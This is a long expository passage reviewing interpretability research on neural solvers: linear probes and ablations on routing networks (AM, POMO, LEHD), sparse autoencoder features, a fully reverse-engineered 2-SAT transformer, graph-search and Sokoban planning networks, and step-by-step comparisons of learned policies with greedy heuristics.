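AM and POMO do most of their computation before the tour begins. An encoder, with three layers in AM and six in POMO, computes a 128-number embedding of each city once, and a small decoder uses these embeddings to score the unvisited cities at every step. LEHD has one encoder layer and six decoder layers, and its decoder recomputes the embeddings of the current city, the starting city and all the unvisited cities at every step. AM and POMO learned by trial and error from the lengths of their own tours, while LEHD learned from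 solved examples.

### Four probing tasks

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, trained linear probes on all three networks. A linear probe multiplies each number in its input by a coefficient and adds up the results. It can do very little computation of its own, so if it predicts a quantity well on new instances, the embeddings probably contain that quantity in an accessible form. Each task concerns two cities, i and j, so the probe takes both embeddings:

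*prediction = w · [h(i), h(j)] + b*

A second version of the probe also receives interaction terms, the products of matching entries in h(i) and h(j). Zhang and colleagues added these because attention compares embeddings by multiplying them.

The first two tasks use the travelling salesman problem. The other two use vehicle routing, in which a vehicle of limited capacity serves customers with different demands over several trips.

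1. Predict the distance between the current city and an unvisited one.
2. Distinguish a step in the optimal tour from a step chosen by the nearest-neighbour heuristic.
3. Predict the sum of two customers' demands.
4. Predict whether two customers belong to the same trip in a near-optimal solution.

The table gives the results of the first two tasks for 100 cities. R² is the share of the variation in distance that the probe accounts for. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random optimal step above a random greedy one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The initial embedding is a linear function of a city's coordinates, computed before any attention layer.

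| Embedding | Distance, R² | Distance, R², with interactions | Optimal step, AUC | Optimal step, AUC, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, initial | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

### How much of the distance score is geometry

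With interaction terms, the initial embedding already reaches 0.71 on distance, and a short calculation explains why. Let p and q be the positions of two cities, measured from the centre of the square. Then

*squared distance = |p|² + |q|² − 2 p·q*

For random points in a square, the last term accounts for 5/7 (71%) of the variance in squared distance, and the first two account for the rest. Interaction terms provide p·q even when the embeddings contain only coordinates, so the score of 0.71 does not require a trained network. If the probe also received the squares of the coordinates, it could reach an R² of about 0.94 on distance, more than POMO's last layer achieves.

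The same formula explains why the scores are low without interaction terms. A probe that only adds a contribution from each city can capture |p|² and |q|² but not p·q. AM and POMO score 0.22 and 0.20, about what we would expect if each embedding recorded only how far its city is from the centre, so these two scores are not evidence that the embeddings represent distances between pairs of cities.

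LEHD's result is much stronger. Its decoder is given the current city, so it can store the distance to that city in each candidate's embedding, where the probe can read it without needing any products. When Zhang and colleagues tested pairs that didn't include the current city, R² on 20-city instances fell from 0.94 to 0.09. So LEHD encodes the distance from the current city to each candidate, which is what the nearest-neighbour heuristic compares, and by the last layer it retains almost no information about the other distances.

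### A probe for short-sightedness

For the second task, Zhang and colleagues computed the optimal tour of each instance and the best tour that the nearest-neighbour heuristic finds from any starting city. They looked for a city where the two tours diverge, then labelled the next city in the optimal tour as a positive example and the next city in the nearest-neighbour tour as a negative example. To check the labels, they forced the nearest-neighbour step into the tour and forbade the optimal step, and kept a pair only if both changes made the best possible tour longer.

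Probes on the initial embeddings score close to chance on this task, with or without interaction terms. A probe given only the distance reaches an AUC of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained networks have learned to avoid short-sighted choices.

A probe can also solve the task by recognising the nearest city and giving it a low score, because the greedy city is always the nearest one available. A network that followed the nearest-neighbour heuristic exactly would have to encode which city is nearest somewhere in its embeddings, so it could do very well on a test meant to show that it isn't greedy. Distance alone is too weak a control, because the length of a step does not determine whether another city is closer. A fairer control would give the probe the length of the step divided by the distance to the nearest unvisited city.

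The networks clearly do more than pick the nearest city, since LEHD's tours on 100 cities are only 0.57% longer than optimal. But the probe may not have found what makes their tours shorter than those built by always going to the nearest city.

The vehicle-routing tasks add less evidence. Demand is one of the inputs, so the initial embeddings predict the sum of two demands perfectly. After the last layer, R² is between 0.87 and 0.96 for 100 customers, so the network has preserved most of this information but did not have to learn it. On the same-trip task, AM's AUC rises from 0.50 in the initial embedding to 0.86 in the last layer, where LEHD reaches 0.85 and POMO 0.77. AM has the highest score although it is not the best solver of the three, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not correspond closely to performance.

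### Control tasks and raw inputs

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In language research, for example, a probe might memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtracts its accuracy on them from the accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy, which supports using linear probes for routing.

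The method has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied it to a probe that other tests had shown to be selective, and the probe still got 74% of the random labels right, probably because embeddings encode which word they belong to, so the labels can be partly recovered from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a random-label task is a poor comparison for a real linguistic task, because the best model for random labels is one that only memorises.

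The original version would be almost useless in routing, because the cities in random instances do not recur the way words do across texts, so there is nothing to memorise. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with random labels, on a fourth network called MatNet, and got an R² of −0.02, but almost any linear probe with enough data would pass that test.

A more useful control keeps the structure that a probe might exploit and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether a language model's internal state at some point in a chain of reasoning will lead to a right answer when transplanted. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so one control shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. A probe that has learned only position will do as well on the shuffled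 labels as on the real ones.

The equivalent in routing would be to shuffle labels among candidates with the same nearness rank. In the second task, every nearest city has the label "greedy", so shuffling within that rank would change nothing. The control probe could then match the real one, which would expose the problem.

Another control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) used it throughout *Beyond Solving*, a study of a route-planning network for real road maps. One of their probes predicts which stop to drop to shorten the route most. With 100 stops, the best choice was among the probe's top five in 70% of cases when it was trained on the network's embeddings, but in only 31% when it was trained on coordinates, travel costs and summary statistics. A simple formula, the length saved by joining a stop's two neighbours directly, put the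 best choice in the top five in 66% of cases. With 500 stops, the probe did better on the raw inputs than on the embeddings, by 34% to 25%.

Narad and colleagues also found that probe accuracy rose during training, which is partial evidence that training, and not only the architecture, produces the information. Zhang and colleagues followed AM and POMO through training and saw the scores on the second task rise quickly in the early stages. Neither study reports results for a network with random weights.

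### Deleting all but two dimensions

Zhang and colleagues then asked which of the 128 dimensions matter most. Their method, CS-Probing, ranks them by the size of their coefficients in the probe and checks that each coefficient is statistically significant. In LEHD, dimensions 31 and 97 ranked highest on the optimal-step task for both 20 and 100 cities. In AM and POMO, the highest-ranked dimensions changed with the number of cities.

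They tested this ranking by ablation. Just before LEHD's output, they set some of the 128 numbers to zero and let the network build its tours as usual:

| Dimensions kept in the last layer | Optimality gap, 100 cities |
|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.57% |
| Only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Only 7 and 78 | 384.19% |
| All except 31 | 0.90% |
| All except 97 | 1.80% |
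| All except 31 and 97 | 60.43% |
| All except 98 and 126 | 0.62% |

The two dimensions are also nearly enough on larger problems. With 1,000 cities, the gap is 3.56%, compared with 3.17% for the full embedding.

This is a real intervention with a large effect, but its position in the network limits what it can show. LEHD turns each candidate's last embedding into a score by a linear formula and moves to the city with the highest score:

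*score(j) = w1·h1(j) + w2·h2(j) + … + w128·h128(j)*

Only this weighted sum affects the choice. In any network with such an output, the right combination of the 128 numbers gives a single number per city that is enough to reproduce every decision. LEHD is unusual because two of the original dimensions come so close to that combination. The ablation therefore shows where the final decision is represented, but not how the network reached it. All six decoder layers still ran with 128 numbers, much as NeuroSAT still ran with its full embeddings when Shoham and colleagues read only 16 entries of them.

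The other rows fit this interpretation. Removing dimension 31 increases the excess tour length by a third of a percentage point, and dimension 32 can replace it almost completely, so several dimensions seem to carry copies of the same score. Without both 31 and 97, the tours are 60% too long, but visiting 100 cities in random order would make them more than 500% too long, so the remaining 126 dimensions must still contain a rough version of the decision. Zhang and colleagues do not report the effect of removing only dimension 97, which would show whether it is necessary.

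The way the dimensions were chosen supports the same conclusion. LEHD was trained to predict the next city in the optimal tour, and the probe's task was to recognise that same city. A probe on the last layer would naturally pick out the dimensions that feed the output, whatever concepts the earlier layers used.

Testing whether LEHD uses distance would require intervening at an earlier layer. After the first decoder layer, a probe predicts each candidate's distance from the current city with an R² of 0.999. One could shift a single candidate's embedding there so that the probe predicts a shorter distance, then check whether LEHD becomes more likely to choose that city.

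Zhang and colleagues also used their finding to change the training, adding a penalty that pushes more of the last layer's numbers towards zero. With 1,000 cities, the gap fell from 3.17% to between 2.87% and 3.05%, depending on the penalty's strength. On a standard collection of benchmark problems, it fell from 5.26% to about 5% at three strengths but rose to 8.61% at the strongest. They call the evidence preliminary, and the best strength differed between test sets.

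### Steering LEHD towards another route

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) intervened before the network's final decision. They first used probes to predict which city the network itself would visit several steps later. On 100-city instances, a probe on LEHD's second-to-last layer predicted the city two steps ahead with 86% accuracy, three steps ahead with 58% and six steps ahead with 17%. Accuracy dropped much faster for AM and POMO.

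A probe might do well just by picking nearby cities, so Askari and colleagues repeated the test only at steps where LEHD did not go to the nearest city. Accuracy two steps ahead fell to 68%, which is still high for a choice among dozens of cities. But this control is incomplete, because LEHD may well visit the skipped city next, and a probe that always favoured the nearest city could then still be right fairly often.

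The intervention is more convincing. At a given step, the researchers took LEHD's first and second choices for the next city and worked out the route it would follow after the second choice. They adjusted the embeddings of the cities two to five steps along that route, in the direction the probes had linked to an upcoming visit, and left the embeddings of the two candidate cities unchanged. LEHD's output shifted towards the second choice. Changes of the same size in random directions, or to cities much further along the route, had no such effect.

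In a second experiment, which used no probes, Askari and colleagues moved the cities on the alternative route closer together on the map, without moving the two candidates for the next step. LEHD again came to favour the alternative, while POMO reacted much less. Moving the same cities apart or in random directions made no meaningful difference.

They also replaced the embedding of LEHD's starting city with that of another city it had already visited. When the replacement lay in nearly the opposite direction, as seen from the current city, LEHD tended to visit the remaining cities in reverse order. POMO kept almost the same order whatever the direction.

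These experiments are good evidence that LEHD uses the likely continuation of the route and the direction of the starting city, neither of which the nearest-neighbour heuristic uses. So although LEHD encodes that heuristic's central quantity, the distance to each candidate, it follows a different procedure.

### A dictionary of features

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts without naming them first. It is a second network that rewrites each embedding x as a longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

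*z = top-k(A x + b), reconstruction = B z + c*

The top-k step keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature. Ideally, an embedding that mixes many concepts will separate into a few active features, each with a single meaning.

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, applied this method to a network with AM's general design. They trained the network by trial and error on instances of 100 cities placed at random in a unit square, and its tours were about 1% longer than optimal. They then trained the autoencoder on the encoder's final embeddings from 100,000 instances. After trying 24 combinations of settings, they chose one with four times as many features as the embedding has numbers and allowed a tenth of the features to be active at once. An embedding of 128 numbers, for example, would give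 512 features, with about 51 active. The reconstruction was nearly perfect, but that is not a demanding test with so many active features.

To interpret a feature, Narad and colleagues plotted the cities of ten instances in the same square and coloured each city by the feature's value. Three types kept recurring:

- boundary features, active for cities on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band around all the cities would form
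- cluster features, active where cities are dense
- separator features, active on one side of a line or curve

All three would be useful to a solver. For instance, an optimal tour visits the cities on the convex hull in their order around it. However, the researchers assigned the labels by eye and chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked. They describe the analysis as mainly correlational and leave causal tests to future work.

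### Convex hull or edge of the square?

All ten instances in a plot share the same square, which makes a feature for hull cities hard to distinguish from one for cities near the square's edge. Either would appear as a bright ring around a dark centre. Among 100 random cities, about 12 lie on the hull, mostly near the edge, and about 19 lie within a twentieth of the square's width from the edge.

The method of plotting favours the simpler explanation, that the features track position in the square. Neighbouring points in the plot usually come from different instances, with different hulls and different dense areas. A true hull feature should therefore produce a speckled ring, with some cities bright and others equally close to the edge dark. A smooth ring would mean that the feature depends mainly on position. Similarly, a cluster feature that is active in the same region in all ten instances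 is tracking that region rather than density.

Separator features are even easier to explain. The network first applies a linear function to the coordinates, and any such function is high on one side of a line and low on the other. So a random direction in the initial embeddings, cut off below some threshold, would already look like a separator.

Two tests could distinguish a hull feature from an edge feature. The first compares cities at the same distance from the edge and checks whether the feature is more active for those on the hull. The second adds a city just outside an existing hull city, which takes the old city off the hull without changing its coordinates. A hull feature should then switch off for the old city, while an edge feature should stay much the same.

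### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformer language models with random weights. In many settings, the features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect the inputs and the architecture more than anything the network learned.

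Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, fixing or nearly fixing them at random values and training the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The second result shows that even a successful edit in a causal test does not prove that the autoencoder found the network's own features.

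They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could check directly how many the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well. The top-k type, which Narad and colleagues used, recovered 43%, and nearly all the features when every feature was equally common.

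Narad and colleagues ran neither kind of random baseline in their 2025 study. They list a comparison with principal components and other standard decompositions as future work. The untrained-network baseline would be especially informative for routing, because the inputs are points in a square and simple functions of position already resemble the reported features.

The hull feature would also suit a causal test. Askari and colleagues found that AM almost never visits the hull cities out of order on uniform instances with 100 cities. If a network of this design uses a hull feature to keep the order, removing that feature should cause many more violations than removing an equally active random feature.

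## Small networks whose whole computation has been worked out

The interventions on routing networks tested one quantity at a time and left most of the computation unexplained. Full reverse engineering aims to describe every step from input to output, as researchers did for the network that adds numbers on a clock face. A demanding test of such a description is to run it in place of part of the network and check whether the answer stays the same. So far this has worked mainly for very small networks. The procedures found in them include brute force, variants of textbook searches and, in one case, a method that no textbook describes.

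### A transformer trained on 2-SAT

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, worked out nearly the whole computation of a network trained on 2-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has two literals. Unlike 3-SAT, 2-SAT has a known fast algorithm. The clause (x or y) means that if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true. The algorithm builds a graph with literals as vertices and these implications as arrows. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, the arrows lead from x to not-x and back. The slow alternative is to try every assignment.

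Palumbo and colleagues generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable random formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, and used 60% of them to train a two-layer transformer. The network takes a formula as a string of symbols and outputs one more symbol for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". It represents each symbol as 128 numbers. In each layer, attention passes information to each symbol from earlier ones, and then 512 neurons process each symbol separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The first layer has one attention head (one set of attention weights), and the second has four. The trained network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

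In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and the first literal. A worst-case calculation showed that most of its attention stays within the clause for any formula, except in the first clause, where some goes to the opening bracket. This layer therefore combines each clause into one embedding. The network gives its answer at the last symbol, where the second layer attends mainly to those ten embeddings.

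Only 34 of the second layer's 512 neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues grouped the formulas by their satisfying assignments to find out what activates these neurons. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and each neuron responds to formulas that one, two or three particular assignments satisfy. Neuron 495, for example, responds to formulas that are true when the fourth variable is true and the other four are false. Together the neurons cover all 32 assignments, and strong activity in any one neuron is enough for a "satisfiable" answer.

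The network thus appears to evaluate the formula under every assignment at once and to output "satisfiable" if any assignment makes it true. A single neuron can check an assignment with a sum and a threshold. It starts from a positive number, subtracts a large amount for each clause the assignment makes false, and stays active only if nothing was subtracted. Palumbo and colleagues show that attention followed by one neuron can do this, although the trained neurons follow this pattern less cleanly.

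Of the 34 neurons, 19 respond to a single assignment. The other 15 respond to one assignment and one or two of its neighbours, meaning assignments that differ from it in a single variable. This may partly be a by-product of how solutions cluster, because flipping a variable with support 0 turns one solution into another. If an assignment satisfies a random formula of this size, a given neighbour also satisfies it about 24% of the time, and the opposite assignment less than 2% of the time. A neuron that checks only one assignment will therefore also seem to respond to its neighbours.

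### Testing the description by replacement

Palumbo and colleagues divide the computation into three steps: parsing the clauses, evaluating the assignments and combining the results. They also define translations in both directions, from the network's numbers to the terms of the description (such as a list of clauses) and back. Four axioms then say what a good description must do for nearly all inputs:

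- **Prefix equivalence:** running the description from the start up to some step gives the same state as running the network that far and translating.
- **Component equivalence:** one step of the description, starting from the network's actual state, gives the network's next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the description replaces everything up to some step, the rest of the network still gives the same answer.
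- **Component replaceability:** the same holds if the description replaces only that step.

The prefix axioms detect errors that build up from step to step. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones, the share of wrong final answers rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, but the component scores of the later steps did not change.

The evaluating neurons were described in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that switch a neuron off. The table gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of formulas that fail each prefix axiom. The component scores for these two steps are the same.

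| Step | State differs | Answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluation, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Evaluation, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The description of the parser matched the network's state on all 80,000 test formulas, ignoring the order of the two literals in a clause. Replacing the network's parser with this description still changed some answers, partly because the translation back into numbers leaves out small influences from earlier clauses.

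The evaluation step is harder to judge. The description fails on a formula if it is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons. If the errors are independent, a failure rate of 18% means that it is wrong about each neuron only about 0.6% of the time. But half the formulas are unsatisfiable, and for those the description only has to predict that every neuron is off. If nearly all the failures are on satisfiable formulas, even the decision trees fail on more than a third of those formulas.

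The low figures for changed answers are weaker evidence for the procedure than they seem. The simple lists cover all 32 assignments, so the description is a correct 2-SAT solver and can disagree with the network only when the network is wrong, which happens about 0.24% of the time. The implication-graph algorithm would agree with the network just as often. Replacing the middle of the network adds little evidence, because even if the lists were shuffled among the 34 neurons, at least one neuron would still switch on for every satisfiable formula and the last step would still answer yes. The comparison of states is therefore the main evidence that links the description to this network.

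The replacement also relied on a boost to the active neurons. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but the translation back into numbers sets every active neuron to 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of the answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the trees. The real network often reaches a yes by adding up several moderately active neurons, so describing it as exhaustive evaluation followed by a clean "or" is an idealisation.

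The results also depend on which states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues applied their axioms to the network that adds numbers modulo 113. The second step failed on essentially every input when they compared the network's intermediate values to one decimal place, but it passed every time when they treated two states as equal if both led to the same later results.

### Why brute force was enough

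The size of the formulas explains much of this result. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, which fit easily into 512 neurons, as Palumbo and colleagues point out. Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Ten variables have 1,024, too many for each to have its own neuron in a layer of 512. Forty variables, the most NeuroSAT was trained on, have about a trillion.

Brute force also suits a wide, shallow network better than following implications does, much as work on algorithmic alignment would suggest. Checking an assignment takes one sum and one comparison, and the network can check all assignments in parallel. Following implications takes sequential steps, and the network has only one layer left after parsing. Repeating the experiment with more variables and the same number of neurons would show whether the network switches to another method or fails to learn the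 task.

### Shortest paths without a textbook algorithm

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) studied two-layer transformers trained to find shortest paths in connected graphs with up to ten vertices. Given a list of edges, a start and a destination, the networks output a path one vertex at a time. They reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs that were not in the training data. The paper found no sign that the networks use a method such as Bellman–Ford, the obvious candidate for this task.

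After the first layer, the embeddings seem to place the graph's edges on a kind of map. Cohen and colleagues compared it with a spectral embedding, which takes each edge's coordinates from eigenvectors of a matrix recording which edges share a vertex. In the network with four attention heads, the distances between edges on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. In the second layer, one head attends to the edges at the current vertex and another to those at the destination.

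They wrote an algorithm based on these observations, called Spectral Line Navigation. At each vertex, it takes the edge that lies closest on the spectral map to any edge at the destination. It found the shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases.

The similar accuracy is weak evidence that the network works this way, because any good shortest-path algorithm would score about the same. Cohen and colleagues also varied the number of eigenvectors from graph to graph. One was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and they used more for the rest, apparently as many as the algorithm needed to succeed. A fixed number would be a stricter test. The correlation also has another possible explanation, because a network that stored ordinary step counts between edges would probably match the spectral map quite well too. Edges many steps apart tend to be far apart on that map.

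They made one prediction from their account, that an embedding needs more numbers than the graph has edges. A graph with ten vertices has at most 45 edges. Networks with 64 numbers per embedding learned the task, but one with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. These results fit the prediction, although any method that records each edge separately might need as many numbers.

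None of these experiments changed the network's activations. One possible test is to move a single edge's embedding closer to the embeddings of edges at the destination and check whether the path then takes that edge. The evidence so far suggests that the network uses a procedure unlike the textbook ones, but does not establish what that procedure is.

### Searching from every vertex at once

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports interventions on six-layer transformers trained on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next vertex on a path between them. The training graphs had to be chosen carefully, because ordinary random graphs rarely require long searches, and networks trained on them handled long searches badly.

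Saparov and colleagues proposed that the network searches from every vertex in parallel, whereas textbook searches explore outwards from the start, a few vertices at a time. Each vertex's embedding holds the set of vertices reachable from that vertex, and each layer merges these sets. If vertex 1 can reach 3 and vertex 3 can reach 5, the next layer records that 1 can reach 5. The range can double with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover paths of 64 steps. Parallel algorithms for reachability use the same doubling.

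To test this, they changed one attention weight at a time, either to zero or to a large value, and called it important if the network's score for its answer fell by more than a set amount or if a later important weight changed. They then altered vertex labels and positions in the input to find out what information each important weight depended on. In almost all of the 2,000 test graphs, the important weights in the trained networks included an unbroken chain of merges along the path from start to goal. They did not find the algorithm when they analyzed a network with random weights in the same way. The studies of GNN-GCP and NeuroSAT did not include this control.

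The procedure is an untidy variant of a known algorithm, in which many merges did not use the largest sets available. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 or 14 steps but no more. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may be at work on the same graphs, because their analysis discards attention steps that don't fit the hypothesis.

The 2-SAT network had only one layer, too few to follow the longest chains of implications even by doubling. Five variables give ten literals, so a chain can be nine implications long, and merging sets would need four layers to cover it.

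### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A network called DRC learned to play by trial and error. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and it updates the numbers for each square mostly from those of the surrounding squares, which is in effect message passing on a grid.

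Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one set of linear probes to predict, for every square, which way the player will next push a box off it, if at all. A second set predicted from which side the player will next step onto that square. Across the grid, these predictions form a plan. The plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles bidirectional search, a textbook method that works from both ends until the two searches meet.

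To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route. They added the probes' directions to the embeddings to erase the short route from the plan and start the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random directions of similar size. In levels where the player had two routes, the rates were 98.8% and 27.8%.

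Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of how the weights produce such a plan in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Single entries of the embeddings already stand for directions, so they did not need probes. If the entry for "right" is high at some square, a box on that square will go right. Of the 96 entries across the three layers, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what those 59 carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 random plan entries still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference in number explains only part of the gap.

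The weights between these entries extend a planned route by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls contribute negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it so that another can replace it. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights that cause this suppression to zero in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed in the plan. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, after which a network trained on 10-by-10 grids solved a 40-by-40 level.

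This is a variant of bidirectional search. A textbook version keeps a list of squares to explore next and usually counts the steps taken, whereas the network extends all its routes at once without counting steps. It tends to take shorter routes only because they connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Their account is partial, since 21 of the 96 entries have no clear meaning and they did not run the description in place of the network. But it explains how the weights build the plan, and the main findings recurred in four other training runs. For a network of this size, it is unusually strong evidence about the procedure.

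### More than one explanation

When one description of a network passes every test, others may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

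Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against the network. They replaced intermediate values in both the algorithm and the network with values from other inputs, then checked whether the outputs matched. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and each did so at several different places in the network. They also started from the network and found many parts that compute "exclusive or" on their own, each of which allowed several interpretations.

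The same objection applies to the 2-SAT network. The output of its first layer contains the whole formula, so a translation allowed to do any calculation could compute the implication-graph algorithm's answer from it. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a simpler case, in which swapping values cannot show whether a node stores a positive number x or its inverse 1/x, because each determines the other. Their axioms can distinguish the two if the translations must be linear.

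Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations need not be unique, as long as they predict what the network does or help people control it. If uniqueness matters, researchers can adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates a stricter criterion with a network that has two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that mentions only one pathway can pass the usual tests, but adding interventions on single components removes the ambiguity.

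Studies of language models in 2026 conflict on whether rival explanations describe different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that subnetworks with different structures were interchangeable in function, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which would mean that rival explanations disagree only about where the mechanism is. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting subnetworks were not interchangeable. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

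The level of detail also affects the explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that explanations in terms of large components stay the same across inputs but look very similar for unrelated tasks, while explanations in terms of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input. The 2-SAT analysis avoids some of this variation because it covers every formula of the given size.

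Whether a network follows a heuristic depends on the procedure it uses, much more than on which neurons carry it out. When rival accounts describe different procedures, it often helps to find an intervention that should have different effects under each. In the 2-SAT network, half of the 32 assignments appear in only one neuron's list, including the assignment covered by neuron 495. If the network works by brute force, silencing that neuron should make it reject formulas whose only solution is that assignment and leave most other answers unchanged. If it uses an implication-graph procedure, there is no reason to expect errors tied to a single assignment.

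### Larger solvers

The 2-SAT result can't carry over directly to a network like NeuroSAT, whose problems are too large for brute force. But transformers can represent better procedures. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a seven-layer transformer that solves 3-SAT by writing out its reasoning. It assumes a value for a variable, deduces what follows and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. The number of written steps can still grow exponentially, though most formulas need far fewer. The researchers also trained networks on records of this procedure, and these worked on new types of formula but did poorly when the number of variables differed from those in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) explains theoretically how transformers can learn depth-first search, a similar step-by-step method. In both cases the procedure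 comes from people, so the results give little evidence of what a network would learn from training on yes-or-no answers.

A larger network may also not have learned a clean procedure. As Saparov and colleagues made their graphs larger, fewer training runs succeeded, and using a larger network did not help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the work of analysing a model grows quickly with its size and the complexity of what it does, and that researchers may identify one mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

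Like the Sokoban network, the colouring network and NeuroSAT apply the same update in every round, so a description of one round would cover the whole run. All three also use LSTM units, whose gates act on each entry of an embedding separately, so single entries may have meanings of their own. In the colouring network, one could check whether any of the 64 entries in a vertex's embedding track its neighbour counts, and then trace the weights that feed those entries.

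A replacement test could next translate the embeddings into a colouring, give each vertex the colour least common among its neighbours, translate the result back into embeddings and let the network finish. If this changed the final colourings no more than a small random disturbance does, and the network's own next round made the same colour changes, that would be good evidence that the network follows Alon and Kahale's recolouring step.

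## Comparing choices: do learned solvers act like known heuristics?

Researchers can compare a network's choices with those of a known heuristic without examining the network's internals, which takes less work than tracing its whole computation. At each step, they check whether the heuristic would have made the same choice from the same partial solution. Running the two separately and comparing the results would be less informative, because one early difference can lead to very different solutions even if both follow almost the same rule. The step-by-step comparison works for networks of any size and for solvers that don't contain a network.

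### A learned policy that mostly picks the smallest degree

LTFT suits this comparison because, like smallest-degree greedy, it builds an independent set one vertex at a time. Its network is a GFlowNet, a type of model that learns to sample good solutions more often than bad ones. Wu and colleagues trained LTFT separately for each size and density of random graph, then counted the rounds in which it picked a vertex with the smallest remaining degree. On graphs with an average degree of 30 or more, it did so in over 85% of rounds, except on those with 3,000 vertices and an average degree of 30. It did so less often on graphs where new vertices tend to attach to well-connected ones, but still in over 75% of rounds when those graphs were large and dense enough.

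These rates are far above chance. On a very large random graph with an average degree of 30, picking remaining vertices at random would select a smallest-degree vertex in about 17% of rounds. Most of those rounds would come near the end, when many remaining vertices have no neighbours left.

LTFT's results are also within about 2% of greedy's at every density on graphs with 1,000 or 3,000 vertices. On graphs with 1,000 vertices and an average degree of 30, LTFT found independent sets averaging 150 vertices, compared with 151 for greedy and about 164 for ReduMIS, a version of the classical solver KaMIS. Similar results alone would be weak evidence that LTFT acts like greedy, because all local methods face the same limits on large random graphs, but LTFT's individual choices also match greedy's.

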